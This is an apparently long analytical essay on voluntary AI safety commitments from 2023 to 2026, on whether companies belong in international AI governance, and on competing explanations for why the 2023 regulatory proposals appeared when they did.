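The Rome Call for AI Ethics was a small precedent within AI. The Vatican organised it, and Microsoft, IBM, an Italian government minister and the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed it in February 2020. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, were very general, and it gave no one access to a model.

### What companies promised in 2023

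On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies made matching commitments on 12 September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the commitments included testing products internally and externally before release, protecting against cyberattacks and disloyal staff, labelling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks.

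The July commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than those already available, and the text listed GPT-4 as an existing model. Companies could therefore promise to test future models without reopening decisions about their current products. The commitments were to last until laws covered much the same subjects. They were also a national arrangement. The US government was the only government to take part, and all fifteen companies were American except Cohere, which is Canadian, and Stability AI, which is British.

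Five days later, four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which had no government members. It was meant to develop good practice and pass information between companies and governments. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a legal reason for such a body. Rival companies that exchange information directly may break competition law, so they need a government or private intermediary.

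The Bletchley Park summit added other governments, and on its second day those participating promised to develop their own testing and safety research as far as their circumstances allowed. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. China had attended the first day but was not part of this arrangement. The outcome was a summary by the British chair, not a signed agreement, and it did not specify how long before release a company had to provide a model or what would happen if the company refused.

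The promise took time to have much effect. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The American institute's formal agreements with both companies in August 2024 probably helped.

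### Whether companies need a seat

Bremmer and Suleyman made the strongest case in 2023 for including companies in international negotiations on AI. They acknowledged that technology companies lack the democratic legitimacy of states, but argued that AI governance could not work without the companies because they control the technology. Suleyman ran Inflection, one of the seven companies that had made promises to the White House the month before he and Bremmer published their argument.

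The argument has three parts. First, companies control the models, so many safeguards depend on them. Ball lists tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data, making models resistant to jailbreaks and supplying them for government tests. Second, companies employ most of the experts, which made recruiting hard for the British taskforce. Third, companies have information that others lack, such as how much compute they used to train a model. President Trump made this argument bluntly in September 2026, telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models".

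This shows that governance needs the companies' cooperation, but not that companies must be parties. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit private chemical plants even though only states have joined the treaty. Each state declares its plants and passes laws requiring their owners to let inspectors in. The chemical industry also advised the negotiators and took part in trial inspections before states finished the treaty. This method is harder to copy for AI because the chemical weapons negotiators already knew what inspectors should look for.

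The two main institutional designs of 2023 treated companies differently. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would include them as partners. Gavi, the vaccine alliance on which it was modelled, reserves one board seat for vaccine makers from industrialised countries and another for those from developing countries. A Collaborative with the same kind of board would give AI companies votes in an international institution. Trager and colleagues, by contrast, chose to certify states and leave companies to national regulators. A state can fine a company or take away its licence, so their scheme does not depend on companies keeping promises, but it requires governments to pass the necessary laws first.

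### The Seoul commitments and the record of compliance

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to twenty. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, so the list was much more international than in 2023. Governments signed separate statements.

The Seoul text was also more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company would define the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. However, each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

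Researchers have since checked how well companies kept both sets of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024, on public evidence that they had met the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero. A company with good but secret security could score zero, because the researchers counted only public evidence. Even so, other companies and governments have little reason to rely on a promise that no outsider can check.

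Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare these frameworks with established practice in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The commitments did not require companies to meet all these criteria, so a low score does not prove a breach, but it does show how little a company could do and still say that it had a framework.

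No one had the authority to settle a 2025 dispute over whether Google had broken its Seoul promises on transparency, and the company faced no penalty. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the promises. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

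### Three pledges in 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of them American. The accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

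1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

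The four layers address a weakness of earlier pledges, which mostly specified what a company would do but not who would check. They were also timely. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team might raise such concerns again, and a board committee could overrule executives who ignored them. But the company hires the auditor and its own directors sit on the committee, so all four layers remain partly under its control.

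In December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have internal controls and board committees. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. The deadlines still make it easier to identify a company that has done nothing.

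The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which the press called the Paris Call, was more clearly international. Government.nl lists nine companies and the leaders of nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Like the Christchurch Call, the declaration contains separate promises for governments and companies as well as joint ones. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both agree to publish their test findings in a standard format, except for sensitive material.

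That last promise could help a country without its own institute use other countries' results, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed all four documents (the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the accord and the Paris declaration).

The Dumfries House Principles followed on 4 December, after King Charles III brought AI leaders together at a Scottish country house in September. Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people must always stay in control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that produced them.

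Reports differ on whether companies signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says only that people from these companies and others contributed. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) says there is no list of signatories. The foundation drafted the principles and presumably knows who signed, so calling the companies contributors is safer.

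| Arrangement | Who took part | What companies promised | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government; fifteen companies by September | Testing before release, security, labels on AI content | No penalty in the text |
| Bletchley testing arrangement, 2023 | Several governments, without China; ten companies | Support for independent tests of their next models | Nothing specified |
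| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Published risk thresholds, and no model that cannot stay below them | Public criticism |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump; six American companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | Deadlines, with no known penalty |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments; nine companies | Disclosure of risks, means of shutdown, outside evaluation "where appropriate" | No penalty in the text |
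| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors from companies, government and universities | General principles | No enforcement |

The promises did not become steadily stronger. The Seoul text has the most demanding promise, because it could require a company to abandon a model. The accord has the clearest timetable and the most detail on who checks the company's work, but it involves only one government.

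### Capture, legitimacy and broken promises

Critics worry about capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may accept costly procedures because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies agreed on the unpublished testing framework of August 2026 at a White House meeting, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Companies that were not at the meeting could not read the framework, so they could not easily prepare for a review under it.

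Supporters of including companies can reply that regulators need their expertise and that companies will lobby anyway, so a formal role at least makes their influence visible. This argument holds for an arrangement that publishes its drafts and names who wrote them, but not for the August framework. It holds only partly for the Dumfries principles, whose text is public although the discussions were confidential.

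The legitimacy objection is about who has the right to decide. Voters can remove a government, but people in Sierra Leone have no say in who runs OpenAI. Bremmer and Suleyman replied on practical grounds that rules made without the companies would fail. This is enough to justify a pledge, because each signatory makes promises only about its own conduct. It is a much weaker reason to let companies vote on rules for everyone else, since an organisation can use companies' knowledge and still leave such votes to states, as the ITU does.

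Critics also say that voluntary promises are unenforceable. After the accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. His list of the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the FTC, as Duball points out. The FTC is the agency best placed to treat a company's broken public promise as deception.

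One reply is that promises can lead to laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as companies had promised in Seoul, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign but remains subject to the Act.

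Ball suggests a different incentive. Developers could choose to join a private certification scheme that the government supervises. In return, the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The risk of losing this protection would give developers a reason to keep meeting the standard, but victims of misuse would have fewer ways to obtain compensation.

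The text of the 2026 accord also allows for later laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. But a pledge can delay legislation, since a government that opposes new laws can cite it as evidence that companies are already dealing with the problem. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

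### Old roles and a new promise

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's design already included companies as advisers, so the 2023 proposals to consult companies only renamed an existing idea. The idea of having companies sign alongside governments was not new either, since the Christchurch Call had done this for online platforms and the Rome Call for AI ethics.

The Bletchley arrangement used the signatory role in a new way, to get government testers access to models that companies had not yet released. Earlier AI pledges had asked companies to respect general values. Large language models gave governments a reason to ask for something more specific, because a few companies had models that officials could not otherwise examine. A seat with a vote, the most radical of the four roles, is still only a proposal for AI, although Comsat had one at Intelsat half a century ago.

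## Why these ideas entered the proposals in 2023

Researchers had discussed parts of most of these ideas for years, but many of them appeared together in plans for international AI institutions within a few months in 2023. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about the papers and the people who wrote them.

| Explanation | What happened | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
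| New evidence | Language models changed researchers' minds | The papers rely on recent findings about these models, and the findings support the rules they propose |
| Attention | ChatGPT made politicians and the public listen to people who already had plans | Drafts predate ChatGPT, and publications bunch together after it |
| Industry interest | AI companies and people close to them promoted rules that suited them | Company staff help write the papers, and the rules cost their employers little or their rivals more |
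| Maturity | The field was growing and would have got there anyway | The same researchers develop the ideas step by step before 2023 |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The two main papers of July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* and the one by Ho and colleagues, are the best test of them. The papers are not independent, since Joslyn Barnhart, Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield, Lewis Ho and Robert Trager worked on both.

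### The dates of the evidence

If ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed researchers' minds, the papers should rely heavily on work that appeared after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The reference list of Ho and colleagues seems to fit, with 25 of its 51 items later than ChatGPT, 22 earlier and four undated. But only six of the later items are technical studies or forecasts, and most of the rest are news reports, opinion pieces and official statements.

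When discussing the dangers that countries share, Ho and colleagues cite ten works, five from each period. The earlier ones include Urbina's work on toxic molecules and the work on the protein model AlphaFold 2, neither of which involved a language model. The later ones include an experiment in which security researchers used ChatGPT to write malware and a news report about a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon.

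*Frontier AI Regulation* has 286 references, many of them web pages without an exact date. Its 87 preprints are easier to place, because each has a record of the month in which it first appeared. The year printed in the list can mislead. For example, the list gives 2023 for the study that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which came out in January 2022. By month of first appearance, 53 of the preprints are older than ChatGPT and 34 are newer. The balance varies from one claim to another:

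| Claim in *Frontier AI Regulation* | Evidence from before ChatGPT | Evidence from after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Models could gain dangerous abilities | Ten of 13 works, including all six on evading human control | The chemistry agent, a study of coding with GPT-4, a report on AI propaganda |
| Abilities can appear unexpectedly | The original measurements, from February and June 2022 | A survey of what researchers know, a reply to critics |
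| Users can get around safeguards | None | All four sources on jailbreaks and hidden instructions |
| Abilities spread quickly | StyleGAN, Gopher, OpenFold | The LLaMA leak, Alpaca |

Evidence from 2023 mattered most for the claim that safeguards fail, which makes sense because attacks on chatbots multiplied once millions of people could use them. The main argument for testing rested on the 2022 emergence studies, which predate ChatGPT but concern large language models. New evidence is therefore a good explanation if "new" means since GPT-3 in 2020, but a much weaker one if it means since ChatGPT.

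This test is limited because a reference list shows what researchers could cite, which may differ from what persuaded them, and any paper published in July 2023 would cite plenty of recent work. Some people also knew unpublished results. OpenAI had been showing GPT-4 to outside experts since August 2022, and several of its staff worked on these papers. GPT-4 could have changed their minds months before anyone could cite it.

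### A record of underestimating language models

*Frontier AI Regulation* also argued that regulators should prepare for faster progress than many people expected, citing forecasters' track record. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had commissioned predictions through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Forecasters estimated the best test scores that any AI system would reach by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options.

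| Test and deadline | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% |

DeepMind's Chinchilla set a record on MMLU in 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the model's score passed the forecast for June 2023 fifteen months early. OpenAI then reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, not far below the 89.8 per cent estimated for human experts.

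*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted, but lucky timing exaggerated this first surprise. Google's Minerva alone raised the best score from about 7 to 50 per cent, and it appeared on the day of the forecast's deadline. Had it appeared a day later, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The 2023 result is better evidence because no similar accident of timing explains its gap of nearly 50 points.

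Forecasters could also learn. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) he compared them with the results. Both scores fell well within the range he had expected. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had updated their median for MMLU to 72.5 per cent, but were far too low again. Steinhardt concluded that experts can forecast such scores fairly well when they make formal predictions and have some incentive to be right, and that his earlier impression that they did badly had come from hallway conversations.

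In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, took part in a larger tournament on risks to humanity, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given a probability of 9.3 per cent to the result that AI reached on MATH and 7.2 per cent to the one on MMLU, while specialists had given 21.4 and 25 per cent. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and specialists 8.6 per cent, that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

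Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest, image-recognition systems did slightly worse than predicted at resisting pictures altered to fool them. Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress in language models, just when people were drafting the 2023 proposals.

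This record is a good reason to test new models and set up regulators early, but a poor argument for compute thresholds. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as its older model Gopher, which scored only 60 per cent on MMLU. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but learned from about four times as much text. A compute threshold would have treated the two models alike, although Chinchilla reached its score a year earlier than forecasters had expected. Exam questions also do not measure danger, so the scores could make severe risks seem closer without showing that any model posed them.

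### An opening for plans already drafted

In 1984, the American political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when an old proposal suddenly becomes possible. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists develop solutions, and the political mood changes, all largely independently of one another. A window opens when the three come together, often after a crisis or an election. Advocates who have a solution ready can then attach it to a problem people are already discussing, but they have to act quickly because attention soon moves on.

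Hatz found a similar idea in research that compares AI with nuclear weapons, including Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before governments debated the Baruch Plan, while ChatGPT had mainly impressed people. If there was a political opportunity in 2023, it came from a display of AI's abilities, and politicians might lose interest if no disaster followed.

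Attention to AI rose in 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI went from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a US Senate committee that the country needed a licensing regime for AI. Another Senate committee held a hearing on rules for AI in May. Ho and colleagues cite seven recent calls for global action on AI, and the six with a date are all from 2023. *International AI Institutions* describes the climate as more favourable to new institutions than in previous years.

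Some drafts were ready before 2023, as Kingdon's account predicts. Ho and colleagues discussed early work at their seminar in September 2022, and Zaidi and Dafoe had circulated their study of the Baruch Plan as a working paper in 2019. Kingdon's account fits the details of the proposals less well. The "frontier AI" class of models and Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs both date from spring 2023, so advocates did more than reuse finished plans.

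Political conditions also ruled out the most ambitious proposals. *International AI Institutions* warned that states had come to prefer extending existing bodies to creating new ones, and that the United States increasingly chose non-binding agreements over treaties. Under these conditions, states could agree to scientific reports, a network of institutes and voluntary pledges, but not to an inspectorate with powers over the leading AI states.

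### What the companies stood to gain

Employees of AI companies had a large part in both papers. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, of whom four list OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. A ninth worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper by Ho and colleagues has eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and one was an OpenAI contractor.

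This invites the charge of regulatory capture. In the classic argument, made in 1971, the economist George Stigler held that regulation can benefit an industry, for instance by keeping out competitors, so established companies have a reason to seek it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, opposed licensing in July 2023 as part of a broader objection to centralised control. He wanted regulators to concentrate on how people use AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks Howard for feedback in its acknowledgements, so its authors probably knew at least some of these objections.

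The paper accepts that licences could concentrate power in the licensed companies, and that governments might abuse their control over AI. It recommends subsidies to help smaller developers comply, action against abuses of market dominance, and waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry they regulated. These safeguards would be useful, but a legislature could easily adopt the licences without them.

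Many of the proposals would also burden the authors' employers. OpenAI or Google DeepMind might have to get a licence to train a model, let outsiders test it, and then withhold or even delete it. A regulator could fine them or shut them out of the market. Ho and colleagues wanted the companies to open their models to an international safety project.

Costly rules can still benefit a company if they hurt its rivals more. The compute threshold does not fit this motive particularly well, because a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted small companies and universities. The advice against publishing the weights of dangerous models fits it better. Such a rule would fall hardest on companies like Meta, which gave away models that others sold, and none of the authors worked there. The timing also suited the companies, which could have kept selling their existing products because the paper considered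 licences potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

Critics of the industry also wanted some of the same regulatory tools. The Future of Life Institute, whose proposed pause would have stopped work on the companies' next models, asked governments to track large amounts of computing power. The draft treaty for a global compute cap would have made GPT-4 illegal. Company interests therefore cannot explain why compute became a popular measure, though they may explain why the company-linked papers attached milder rules to it.

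### Researchers on both sides of ChatGPT's release

The strongest evidence that these ideas matured gradually is that many of the same people worked on them before and after November 2022. Allan Dafoe worked on the 2018 report on malicious use, the 2019 analysis of accidents, misuse and structure, and the history of the Baruch Plan before helping Ho and colleagues write the paper on international institutions. Duncan Snidal, whose work on hard and soft law Erdélyi and Goldsmith had used to design their organisation, also helped write that paper. In 2022, a year before his certification scheme, Trager proposed sharing AI technology with countries that stayed out of the race.

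The instruments have a similar history. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites seven works on having outsiders audit AI systems, and six of them are older than ChatGPT, so the idea was already available in the spring of 2023.

Jess Whittlestone's career fits the maturity explanation less neatly. In 2021 she and Jack Clark proposed that governments measure AI systems, but only those any customer could buy. Two years later she was a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which cites the 2021 plan in support of audits and supervision of model development, and also discusses licences for training a model. Clark, by then at Anthropic, appears in the acknowledgements of both July papers. Moving from measuring products to controlling their development was a large step for two years of ordinary academic progress. New evidence could explain it, if GPT-4 convinced her that waiting for a product was too risky.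 Political attention could also explain it, if she had held back stronger proposals until politicians might accept them.

Other observations are just as hard to assign to one cause. Work had begun by the seminar of September 2022, before ChatGPT, which fits both the attention and maturity explanations, but the participants could already have read the studies of sudden abilities. Exempting existing models from licences suited the companies, but it also followed from the view that those models posed no severe risk. Dafoe already held many of his ideas when he moved from Oxford to DeepMind, before 2023. This counts against the simplest version of the industry explanation, although a company may choose to hire people whose ideas it finds acceptable.

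Attention to AI best explains the timing. The gradual growth of a research field does not account for so many proposals between April and August of one year, and much of the technical evidence had been available since 2022. But attention does not explain why the proposals concentrated on testing general-purpose models. The research on language models was probably decisive there. The two July papers would be easier to interpret if their early drafts were public. If a draft from September 2022 already contained tests before release and rules for the most capable models, it would greatly strengthen the case that the proposals came from a maturing field. If it discussed only panels and treaties, that would suggest that its authors changed their minds over the following nine months.
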